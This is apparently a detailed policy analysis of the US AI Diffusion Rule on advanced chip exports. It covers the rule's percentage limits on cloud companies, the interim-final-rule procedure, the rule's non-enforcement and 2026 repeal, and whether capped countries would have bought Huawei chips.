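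Google's concrete requests were for BIS to have more resources, use AI to monitor supply chains and smuggling, and process licenses faster. Google promised a more detailed analysis of the rule by the 15 May comment deadline, but BIS announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May.

### How the 7% limit worked for two companies

The four companies faced the same percentage limits, but these allowed them different numbers of chips. The table shows this with two invented American cloud companies. Both have universal approval and plan to have 40,000 H100s in Malaysia.

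| H100s owned by the company | Large US base | Fast growth abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| In the United States | 800,000 (80%) | 110,000 (55%) |
| In Tier 1 countries abroad | 120,000 (12%) | 30,000 (15%) |
| In all Tier 2 countries | 80,000 (8%) | 60,000 (30%) |
| In Malaysia | 40,000 (4%) | 40,000 (20%) |
| Maximum allowed in Malaysia | 70,000 | 14,000 |
| Maximum allowed in all Tier 2 countries | 250,000 | 50,000 |

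The first company could add another 30,000 chips in Malaysia. The second would exceed the limit there by 26,000 chips and the limit for Tier 2 as a whole by 10,000. To keep its 40,000 chips in Malaysia, the second company would have to own about 571,000 worldwide, so it would need to buy 371,000 more and put them outside Malaysia. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $9.3 billion.

The regulation counted only chips that a company or its parents and subsidiaries owned, so computing power that a cloud company rented from another operator in Texas would not have raised its limit abroad. This also favored companies that had already bought large numbers of chips for their own American data centers.

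The second company could instead have applied for ordinary licenses under Malaysia's country cap, in competition with other applicants, or sought national validated end user status. That status was open to American companies and allowed about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. The 7% limit applied only to companies with universal status, so a company with only national approvals seems not to have been subject to it. But it would have needed a separate approval for each country and would have had to meet the same security standards. Glueck does not discuss this route in his posts.

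Patel and colleagues expected the major American cloud companies to keep well over half of their computing power at home for the next few years and stay safely above the 75% requirement for Tier 1. For these companies, the percentages mattered mostly in a few countries with unusually large projects, such as Google's data center in India, which was announced after the withdrawal.

Developers that build data centers and lease the space had more to fear, because they depended on tenants who could install enough chips. Scala Data Centers, for example, planned a 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil, with enough power for 3.4 million H100s. American tenants with universal approval would have needed a combined 48 million H100s worldwide to fill it.

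### Oracle in Malaysia and its Chinese customers

Oracle was more like the second company in the table than the first. In October 2024 it had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in cloud services in Malaysia. A third of that money would buy about 87,000 H100s, and Oracle would have needed more than 1.2 million worldwide to keep that purchase within the 7% limit. Patel and colleagues judged Oracle "way over the limitations". They judged that Microsoft's own Malaysian plans would put it "right up against the line", despite its much larger base.

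These judgments come from the analysts' estimates of planned capacity, not from company accounts, but they closely match the two companies' positions. Microsoft could accept the rule if Washington removed the numerical limits. Oracle would have had to change its plans or ask for special treatment, and Patel and colleagues concluded that it stood "to lose the most".

Patel said on the podcast that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He thought some of the capacity companies like Oracle were adding in Malaysia was "probably for ByteDance and other clients". This is an analyst's opinion, and cloud companies rarely name these customers. Renting chips to them was generally legal at the time.

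The percentages would have limited Oracle's Malaysian data centers no matter who the customers were. Another condition of universal approval affected Chinese customers more directly. An approved company needed BIS's permission before letting any business based outside Tier 1 train a controlled model on its chips, even those in the United States. This applied only to training runs of at least 10^26 computing operations, about twice what Meta had used for its largest open model, according to Patel and colleagues. Few projects were that large in early 2025, and customers could still run finished models.

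Glueck did not mention ByteDance in his three posts. On diversion, he argued that Oracle owned and ran the chips in its data centers and knew "exactly where these GPUs are and how they are being used". This is a good answer to worries about smuggling, since a large American company is unlikely to ship its own servers to China, but it doesn't address the worry about Chinese companies renting the chips.

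However, Glueck suggested that the government find out who controlled the very largest clusters and who their customers were, and regulate those. The November 2026 rule partly follows this approach, but its threshold for Chinese customers, about 760 H100s, is hundreds of times lower than the one he had in mind. If Oracle's Malaysian data centers do serve ByteDance on the scale Patel believed, the new control could affect that business more directly than the percentages would have.

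### The charge that the rule favored the largest clouds

Critics accused BIS of protecting the biggest American cloud companies. Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Brookings expected a "cartel of privileged companies" that would use their closeness to BIS to preserve their advantage and would benefit as scarcity raised the price of computing power. Such a price increase seems likely in a Tier 2 country that had used up its cap, since approved companies would have been among the few remaining suppliers.

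Large American cloud companies had an advantage over foreign competitors. Heim explained that Microsoft could use one approval for data centers in every Tier 2 country, while G42 would have needed one approval for the UAE and another for Kenya. The large American companies also had lawyers and experience with FedRAMP. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist on the same podcast, doubted that a small cloud company in Nepal would get through the approval process, but also asked whether it should be building an AI data center at all.

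It is less clear that the companies sought this advantage. Patel and colleagues infer regulatory capture from the rule's effects and cite no evidence that Microsoft, Amazon or Google asked for it. All three objected within two months. Goodrich found their objections unsurprising, because companies rarely welcome a regulator even when the regulation also burdens their competitors. He compared them to car makers' early opposition to seat belts. A company may also prefer a large, open market to a protected share of a smaller one.

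Glueck had heard the argument that the rule would protect American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud networks, from foreign competition. He called this bizarre and replied, "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way." Oracle had some standing to say this, since Glueck listed it among the companies that could apply for universal approval. But his reply addressed only foreign competition, not the possibility that the rule would help Microsoft, Amazon and Google more than Oracle, which is the more obvious reason for Oracle to oppose it. He came closest to raising this in February, when he complained that the percentages created "enormous disparities among vendors".

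Heim wondered how much of the public anger reflected real financial losses rather than the chance to get the rule repealed under a new president. Goodrich suggested watching what companies told their shareholders, because some had predicted disaster from earlier controls and then reported no effect. No company had warned its shareholders of harm from the rule when Heim and Goodrich spoke in January, though the rule was only days old. BIS never enforced the limits, so the companies' later financial results don't show what losses the rule would have caused.

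### The percentages after May 2025

Two senators wanted to keep part of what the cloud companies had opposed. In July 2025 Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state about the rule that was to replace the tiers. They agreed that the AI Diffusion Rule had been too complicated, but they wanted its replacement to encourage companies to keep most of the computing power used to train frontier models in the United States and to set strong security requirements for data centers abroad. They feared a repeat of the decline in chip manufacturing, where the American share of world production had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%.

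Their request was narrower than the original limits, which counted all of a company's advanced chips, including those that ran Glueck's accounting software. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still contained the old percentages in August 2026, three months before the repeal.

The Washington Post opinion piece *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* recalls that Microsoft and Oracle had loudly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, but describes "surprising support from heavy hitters in the industry" for new efforts in Congress to write chip controls into law, after several years of shortages. Cloud companies have good reason to treat the two kinds of control differently, because the rule's percentage limits restricted where they could put their own chips, while restricting sales to Chinese buyers can leave more chips for them.

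## The complaint that the rule was issued without prior comment

Critics who wanted the whole rule withdrawn, such as Oracle, and those who wanted to keep part of it, such as Microsoft, could both complain that BIS had made it binding before asking for public comment. The law allowed BIS to do this. The Trump administration then left the rule in the regulations for 18 months without enforcing it, and repealed most of it by the same procedure.

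### How an interim final rule reverses the usual order

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a US agency normally publishes a proposed regulation, accepts written comments from the public for a month or two, and then publishes a final rule that responds to the main comments. This process often takes more than a year. If the agency ignores a serious objection, an affected company can ask a court to strike down the rule.

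An agency issuing an interim final rule publishes the binding text first and collects comments afterwards. It may then revise the rule in response or leave it unchanged for years. Glueck, the Oracle executive, compared the term to "jumbo shrimp" and wrote, "It's not interim at all. It's every bit final."

He was right about its legal force, although comments on such rules sometimes precede real changes. In September 2025 BIS rescinded a Biden-era interim final rule on firearms exports. Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule and Revises ECCNs for Firearms* (2025) describes the revision as a response to public comments. The change of president probably mattered at least as much as the comments.

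### Why BIS could skip the proposal

BIS issues its regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One section of that law, *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024), exempts export controls from the APA's rulemaking requirements and, with two exceptions, from its provisions on judicial review. BIS routinely relies on this section. In a later rule on another subject, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), BIS cites the exemption as permission to act "without prior notice and comment".

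The same section does require the president to notify two congressional committees before any change to the export regulations and explain the reasons for it. TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* quotes Nvidia's Ned Finkle complaining that the AI Diffusion Rule was "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". But the law entitles those committees only to notice and an explanation, not to a vote.

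The APA itself also exempts the "foreign affairs function" of the United States. In March 2025, the Trump administration's State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade fell under this exception. Trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to make the final decision on that. BIS had little need for the declaration because its own exemption already covered export controls. Still, the declaration made it awkward for the new administration to criticize the old one for skipping public comment.

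In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS noted that the 2018 law requires its rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". It said it had therefore delayed compliance to give companies "time to familiarize themselves with the rule, and to provide comment on it". That is a good reason for a delay, but it doesn't explain why BIS could not have published a proposal some months earlier.

### What the critics said was wrong with the procedure

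The published rule was shorter than the 200 pages Glueck and Finkle complained of, but it contained about 48,600 words and amended ten parts of the export regulations. It introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, and BIS published it five days before a change of president. The political appointees who had approved it would leave office before most companies had finished reading it, and would not have to answer the comments they had invited.

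The National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, made the mildest form of the complaint in *NFTC Calls for Regular Order in Export Control Rulemaking Process*. It said its members supported the rule's security aims but were "deeply concerned" that BIS had developed it "outside of standard rulemaking procedures". It saw a pattern of such rules in the administration's last days. The larger technology and chip associations had already complained of haste and poor consultation in their December and January letters.

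Glueck claimed that there had been no consultation at all, and he listed practical questions that he thought BIS had not considered. He asked, for example, whether replacing old chips with new ones would count toward a country's cap, and how the rule would treat banks that run cloud equipment in their own buildings. He also asked about data centers that one company owns and another manages. A comment period brings out questions like these, which he raised ten days before publication.

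Some defects in the published rule support him, such as its contradictory conditions for national validated end user status and the gaps in its exception for chip manufacturing. A public draft would probably have exposed both problems before the rule became law.

Foreign governments had even less opportunity to respond than American companies. If BIS had published a proposal first, the Polish and Swiss governments could have asked, before the agency decided, why their countries had dropped off the draft's favored list.

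### The case for acting first

The Bureau of Industry and Security had also issued its chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 as interim final rules, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies had much longer to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule than for the 2023 controls.

| Rule | Published | Compliance due | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 23 days |
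| AI Diffusion Rule, leaked draft | Not published | Not fixed | 60 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule, final text | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 120 days |
| Remote-access rule of 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | None for new sales, 90 days for existing services |

The earlier controls are a limited precedent for skipping public comment because they applied to China and some other countries of concern, while this rule imposed new licensing on Poland and India. An agency has more justification for acting without warning when a rule targets an adversary than when it affects an ally.

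The usual argument for issuing a restriction without prior comment is that buyers who see it coming will stockpile. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it opposed pausing the rule. The argument is weaker here than it would be for a rule that took effect overnight, because BIS gave buyers four months' warning and let shipments already on their way on 15 May arrive as late as 16 June. Israel's defense establishment reportedly used the four months to buy chips. The argument still has some force, because publishing a proposed rule first would have lengthened the buying period, perhaps by a year.

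Biden's officials also denied ignoring the industry and said they had weighed its views for eight months. Glueck's claim of "no consultation" is therefore probably too strong. But private meetings are a poor substitute for a published draft, because officials choose whom to meet and nobody else can check what they heard. After the rule was published, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) scheduled a one-hour public briefing by video.

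Eight months of discussion also suggest that BIS could have published a proposal in the second half of 2024 and might then have had time to finish the rule before Biden left office.

### From 60 days to 120

On 5 January 2025 Glueck wrote that the draft would take effect 60 days after publication. Ten days later BIS allowed 120 days, and a year for a few of the security requirements on approved data centers. It is not known whether industry pressure caused the change. The timing is consistent with that, since Oracle and the associations were complaining about haste in those weeks, but BIS attributed the delay to the 2018 law and the rule's worldwide reach.

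Giving companies 120 days to comply instead of 60 gave the new commerce secretary time to drop the rule before anyone had applied for a license under it. With 60 days, companies would have had to comply from 16 March, eight weeks into the new administration. TechNet wrote to him on 20 March and the Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments on 15 April, so both would have been asking him to undo a system already in operation.

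### Sixty-seven comments

The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) held 67 comments on 17 May 2025, two days after the deadline. That is few for a rule that affected chip sales to every country. Several of the most vocal critics had made their case elsewhere, Microsoft and Oracle on their websites and Google in its advice to the White House on AI policy. The bureau also announced the rule's withdrawal two days before the deadline, so anyone still drafting a comment had little reason to finish it.

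The official count doesn't break the comments down by author or position. Organizations published at least five of the comments themselves, including those from DIGITALEUROPE and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to rethink the whole rule, while Anthropic wanted the rule kept in force during any revision. A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed limits on the spread of AI models on the grounds that developers learn from how people around the world use them.

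These five comments are too few to show what most commenters wanted, but they show that BIS received arguments both for keeping the rule and for scrapping it. BIS announced its decision before the comment deadline, so it cannot have considered all the comments first.

### Lawsuits and the Congressional Review Act

A lawsuit would have been a poor way to challenge the procedure because the 2018 law blocks the usual claim that an agency failed to take comments. A company would have needed another argument, such as that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. By February, companies could also hope that the new administration would drop the rule, which would be quicker and cheaper than a trial.

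Congress could also have overturned the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to both houses and gives them 60 days to disapprove the rules under special procedures. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that a successful resolution also bars the agency from reissuing a rule in "substantially the same form". That would have been a drawback for an administration that said it wanted a replacement, since opponents could have challenged any new worldwide chip rule as too similar to the old one.

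Senator Warren, a critic of the withdrawal, later invoked the act. On 19 November 2025 she asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the Commerce Department should have sent Congress the press release announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

Commerce replied that the press release was only a first step toward repeal and that it told the public how the department would use its discretion. GAO's decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, agrees that the planned repeal was not yet final, so Congress had no repeal to review. But it finds that the order not to enforce was final and covered every exporter, which made it a rule. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

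GAO distinguished Commerce's action from ordinary enforcement decisions, such as a prosecutor's choice of which cases to pursue. Those decisions leave everyone's legal duties unchanged, whereas Commerce was acting as if the duties no longer existed. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress, so under GAO's reasoning it could not yet properly take effect.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

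GAO could not force the department to act, and BIS still did not enforce the rule, but the decision left exporters in an uncomfortable position. Suppose a distributor had shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish cloud company in September 2025. The written regulation required a license for an order that large, but BIS had told its officials to ignore the requirement. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory have pursued this one until September 2030. The distributor's obvious defense would have been that it relied on the government's own announcement. Pillsbury still advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

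A second, more practical problem was uncertainty about an older license requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, wherever those companies operated. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters could reasonably wonder whether it had stopped enforcing the older requirement too. If it had, they could have sold the chips to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia without a license.

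BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance is dated 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the industry's confusion directly to the May 2025 announcement. BIS also told genuine data-center operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using chips they already had, which suggests it expected to find that some of those chips should have had a license.

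A formal repeal could have settled these questions, and BIS came close to one early in 2026. On 26 February, the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule to rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to the blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS then planned to finish the repeal by the end of September. It missed that date.

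Miller & Chevalier describe an agency slowed by staff turnover and a long government shutdown. This can't fully explain the delay in repealing the tiers, because BIS acted quickly on other rules. In September 2025 it extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended that measure by formal rule within six weeks, when trade talks with China made it inconvenient. It could have suspended the tiers in the same way. More likely, the administration had tied the repeal to a replacement and could not agree on its contents.

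### A repeal by the same procedure

The repeal of 19 November 2026 was part of an interim final rule. BIS put the text on public display three days before it took effect and is accepting comments for 60 days afterwards. Sellers had to follow the new licensing requirements for Southeast Asia and Brazil at once. This gave companies much less time to prepare than Biden's procedure did.

There are two arguments for issuing the rule without prior comment. Congress had openly discussed its main subject, Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, and the House had passed a bill on it by Representative Michael Lawler (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The officials who issued the rule will also still be in office when the comments arrive, so they can correct their mistakes. But Morrison Foerster found that the industry had not anticipated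 some of the changes, and BIS acted within days of the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, during a scandal about diverted chips.

The repeal also shows that BIS could have removed the tiers at any time. GAO had cited the APA's notice-and-comment process when it described the steps Commerce still had to take, but BIS did not need a proposal to repeal the rule, just as it had not needed one to issue it.

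### Was the procedure the real objection?

The lack of prior comment was probably not the main objection for most of the companies. ITI asked for a proposal instead of a binding rule on 7 January 2025, when Biden had 13 days left in office. His administration could not have taken comments and finished a rule in that time, so the request amounted to leaving the decision to Trump. Companies that disliked the caps could ask for a proposal without arguing against national security, and associations whose members disagreed about the caps could sign the same letter.

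The positions that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Glueck took on withdrawal also suggest that neither wanted the public to comment before the tiers were removed. The Trump administration dropped the rule by press release while the comment period was still open, and Huang praised the decision. Glueck had asked the government to withdraw the rule first and consult on a new one afterwards.

Allied governments had a stronger case for this complaint. Poland mainly asked for a reason, and in an ordinary rulemaking BIS would have had to respond publicly to a serious objection from Warsaw. The response might have been vague, especially if the reason was classified, but Polish officials would at least have had a written explanation to contest.

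## Would Tier 2 countries have turned to Chinese chips?

Nearly every company and association that attacked the AI Diffusion Rule warned that capped countries would buy Chinese chips instead. For that to happen, the cap had to leave a country short of chips, China had to have chips to spare, those chips had to run the buyer's software well enough, and the buyer had to be willing to risk a quarrel with Washington. In 2025 only the shortage was likely, and only in a few countries. By September 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had better products and was bidding for foreign contracts, but it still had no confirmed export sale.

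### Which countries would have run short

The Carnegie Endowment considered the cap of 50,000 H100s enough for much commercial use in most countries, because most data centers hold far fewer. It expected India to reach the cap quickly. Malaysia and the Gulf states also had plans far beyond it. According to Harithas, nearly half of Malaysia's projected 3.5 gigawatts of data center capacity was suited to Nvidia's most advanced processors. That share would hold about 1.2 million H100s, 24 times the country's cap.

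But much of this demand came from Chinese companies. Harithas cites a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. ByteDance could already buy Huawei's chips at home, and it presumably rented abroad because it wanted Nvidia's. If the cap had led it to buy Huawei's chips instead, Huawei would have had fewer left to export.

A Malaysian or Emirati company that had used up its country's allotment also had easier options than changing suppliers. It could seek BIS approval as a data-center operator, or rent from an American cloud company that already had approval.

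### Huawei's output in 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He expected most of them to stay in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Chinese demand exceeded a million processors, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Even if every Ascend had matched an H100 and Huawei had exported them all, the total would have equaled the caps of only four Tier 2 countries.

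Low numbers suited Kessler because they suggested that his agency's controls were working. Other estimates were much higher. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* gives SemiAnalysis's figure of about 507,000 Ascends shipped. The Wire China describes a report of SMIC, the Chinese foundry that manufactures Huawei's designs, reaching 50,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 200,000 figure excluded a stockpile of 2.9 million Ascend dies, the bare processors inside finished chips, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

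A die also needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside it, and US controls had cut China off from the newest kinds. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC's factories could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei was using, so memory limited production more than the supply of dies did.

Even the higher estimates don't suggest a surplus, because 507,000 chips would have met about half of Chinese demand. China also remained a large market for American chips. In August 2025 Lennart Heim of RAND expected Nvidia to send it 700,000 to 1 million H20s that year, according to TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025).

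### Performance and software

In 2025, US officials and Huawei itself said the company's Ascend chips were a generation or more behind Nvidia's. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, acknowledged that a single Ascend could not match an Nvidia chip. Huawei compensated by linking very large numbers of them into one machine, much as Oracle's Ken Glueck had suggested buyers could do. The method works but uses more electricity, which the Gulf states could easily supply. It also requires more chips per customer, which was a problem for Huawei because its chips were in short supply.

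Software was the other difficulty. Most AI developers work with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and Heim thought Huawei's equivalent was years behind. That gap matters less to customers who only run finished models than to those training new ones.

In September 2026, leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more Chinese chips to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek planned to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. By then, Huawei's chips were probably good enough for a government that wanted to run an open model on its own data, but they were a poor choice for a company like G42 that hoped to train frontier models.

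### Huawei's offers abroad

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS announced that it would withdraw the tiers, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, helped launch a national AI system running on Huawei chips. TrendForce (2025) reported that the local operator, Skyvast, planned to install 3,000 processors by 2026 with a Chinese partner. Teo's office soon retracted her remarks about Huawei. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

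Malaysia had a good reason to back away. That same month, the Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate US trade restrictions, because Huawei made them with American technology. After Beijing protested, the department deleted that phrase but kept the threat of penalties. The warning made Chinese chips riskier to buy just as Washington dropped the cap. It also weakens Brookings's prediction that capped countries would develop supply chains outside US jurisdiction, since Washington claimed jurisdiction even over Huawei's chips.

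The known offers were small, and none had led to a confirmed export by September 2026.

| Buyer, and when the press reported it | Offer or plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skyvast, Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 processors | Official retracted her remarks |
| UAE, July 2025 | Low thousands of Ascend 910Bs | No interest from potential buyers |
| Saudi Arabia, July 2025 | Low thousands of Ascend 910Bs | Advanced talks, no known deal |
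| Thailand, July 2025 | Low thousands of Ascend 910Bs | No known deal |
| Egyptian government, August 2026 | 2,008 Ascends, mostly 950DTs | Egypt announced an Nvidia data center |
| Malaysian government, September 2026 | Ascend 910Cs, number unknown | No decision by 8 September |

This record is weaker evidence against the objectors than it looks, because BIS never enforced the cap and most of these buyers could get Nvidia chips. The Gulf comes closest to a real test, because companies there needed licenses, and G42 and Humain waited until November 2025 for theirs. During that wait, Huawei offered its older Ascend 910B to buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but closed no known deal. But the Gulf buyers expected well over a million American chips and had little reason to risk losing them for a few thousand Ascends.

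Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centers with 2,008 chips, which had roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia processors, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single Egyptian buyer could have imported about that much computing power in US chips in a year without a license. The State Department still tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo.

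*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that soon after the visit, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center built on Nvidia technology. At $25,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy at most 40,000 chips, so even this deal could have fitted under the cap. Huawei's bid probably helped Egypt get Washington's attention, so Chinese chips can affect a negotiation even if nobody buys them.

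Malaysia's second project is the best evidence for the objectors. In September 2026 the government was leaning toward Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) program to gain more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Stan (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, found no announced decision.

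A shortage does not explain Malaysia's interest, because the entire budget would buy fewer than 20,000 H100s, about 40% of the abandoned cap, and Malaysian buyers could still import Nvidia chips without a license in September. Fear of losing that access may have contributed, since Washington had been drafting restrictions on Malaysia for more than a year.

### Supply at the end of 2026

Huawei's production problems continued in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60%, citing tight component supply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own memory.

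Companies based in Tier 2 countries directly bought at most about 2% of what Nvidia sold in fiscal 2026. Huawei could therefore have replaced those purchases in theory, but only by diverting a large part of its output from Chinese customers. It could not also have replaced the chips that American cloud companies were installing in the same countries.

Xu said in the autumn that Ascend sales in China had overtaken Nvidia's, according to a Russian-language report, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weak evidence about exports, because Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China. The first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, was being shipped to China came at a congressional hearing in July 2026, Legis1 reports. China would have less need of these imports if it had chips of its own to spare for export.

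The performance gap may also be growing. TrendForce's *NVIDIA–Huawei AI Chip Gap Could Reach 17× by 2H27* takes its headline figure from an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations by Chris McGuire, who wants to keep export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

Huawei is still looking for customers. Its regional cloud chief said in June that the company was considering deploying its Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It also hopes to sell them in South Korea, which was in Tier 1.

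### Chinese models and cloud services

Chinese AI can spread without Chinese chips, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and run them on Nvidia hardware. Harithas argued that the rule's exemption for open models encouraged this, since China contributed more of them than any other country. A country short of chips would also have had more reason to use a free, efficient model than to train its own. China could plausibly have gained from the rule in this way, but chip companies had warned about losing customers to Chinese chipmakers, and a Polish company running DeepSeek on H100s is still Nvidia's customer.

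Chinese cloud companies are expanding too. Tanner reports one such plan in *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*. On 30 November 2026 Huawei opened its Ascend 950 clusters to overseas cloud customers, two months after launching them in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Foreign customers can now rent Huawei's chips without importing any. But the service draws on the same scarce supply, so renting chips to foreign customers leaves fewer available for customers in China.

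Chinese technology was already common in the Gulf before the tiers. Lee cites a database with dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. Much of this work involved surveillance and "smart city" systems, and the largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. These ties give Huawei and other Chinese companies access to potential buyers, but have not yet led to large sales of computing power.

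### The 5G comparison

The objectors' best argument is that a government that doubts American supply may buy some Huawei chips early and train its engineers to use them. This argument does not depend on how many chips Huawei could export in 2025. Microsoft warned that customers' loss of confidence in American supply would help China spread its AI technology as it had spread its 5G networks. Some Trump officials made a similar case for approving the Gulf deals quickly, fearing that Huawei would lock in customers with small sales and ship larger volumes later.

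Other officials concluded from the same offers that the United States could take its time and demand stricter security at foreign data centers, because Huawei could spare only a few thousand chips, and not its best ones. The Gulf companies waited for American chips over the next few months, which supported this view. But the American advantage is temporary, since export controls will at best slow Huawei and SMIC, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

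The comparison with 5G accurately describes Huawei's methods. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026, in Portuguese) likens Huawei's bid for AI data centres in Egypt to its rise from an almost unknown supplier to the world's largest maker of network equipment. A small first contract shows other buyers that the product works. Beijing also supports the export campaign, and Huawei already knows many of these governments from selling them telephone networks.

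The AI chip market is very different from the 5G market, though. When countries were choosing 5G suppliers, Huawei could deliver in volume, often at lower prices than its European competitors, and TSMC still made Huawei's most advanced chips. No American company sold a complete 5G radio network. The dominant supplier of AI chips is American, while Huawei is raising prices and rationing memory.

Phone companies that already had Huawei's 4G equipment found it easier to add Huawei's 5G. With AI chips, the existing technology favors Nvidia, because most AI developers already use its tools. The cap would also have let every Tier 2 country keep buying Nvidia chips. Data centers replace their processors more often than phone companies replace base stations, so a few early sales would tie a country to Huawei for less time.

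The 5G comparison is therefore a poor guide to 2025 through 2027, when the caps would have applied. It may fit the 2030s better, since Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease as 2030 approaches. Washington could have raised the caps before then, but a government that had already decided to depend less on American permission might not have changed its mind. Harithas suggested that such countries might join together to build a modest AI industry of their own, rather than move up to Tier 1 or drift toward China. Malaysia was never under a cap, but it will still become slightly less dependent on Washington if it buys Huawei's chips for its national data while American companies install large numbers of Nvidia's in Johor.

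## How the decision to withdraw the rule was reached

Donald Trump took office five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, and his administration left the rule in place for sixteen weeks. Officials talked about improving it, and in late April they were still considering changes that would have made it stricter for some buyers. By 7 May they had decided to drop it, and BIS announced the decision on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply.

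Few participants in the internal debate described it under their own names, so the table gives the type of source for each step.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump orders a review that covers export controls | Document |
| After 29 January | Howard Lutnick, nominated as commerce secretary, declines to predict the rule's fate | Named official, in writing |
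| After 27 February | Jeffrey Kessler, nominated to head BIS, reports "concerns" about the rule | Named official, in writing |
| March | Lutnick wants export controls included in trade talks | Named official, as reported by Reuters |
| About 11 April | Seven Republican senators ask Lutnick to withdraw the rule | Document |
| 29 April | Officials consider replacing the tiers with agreements between governments | Three anonymous sources |
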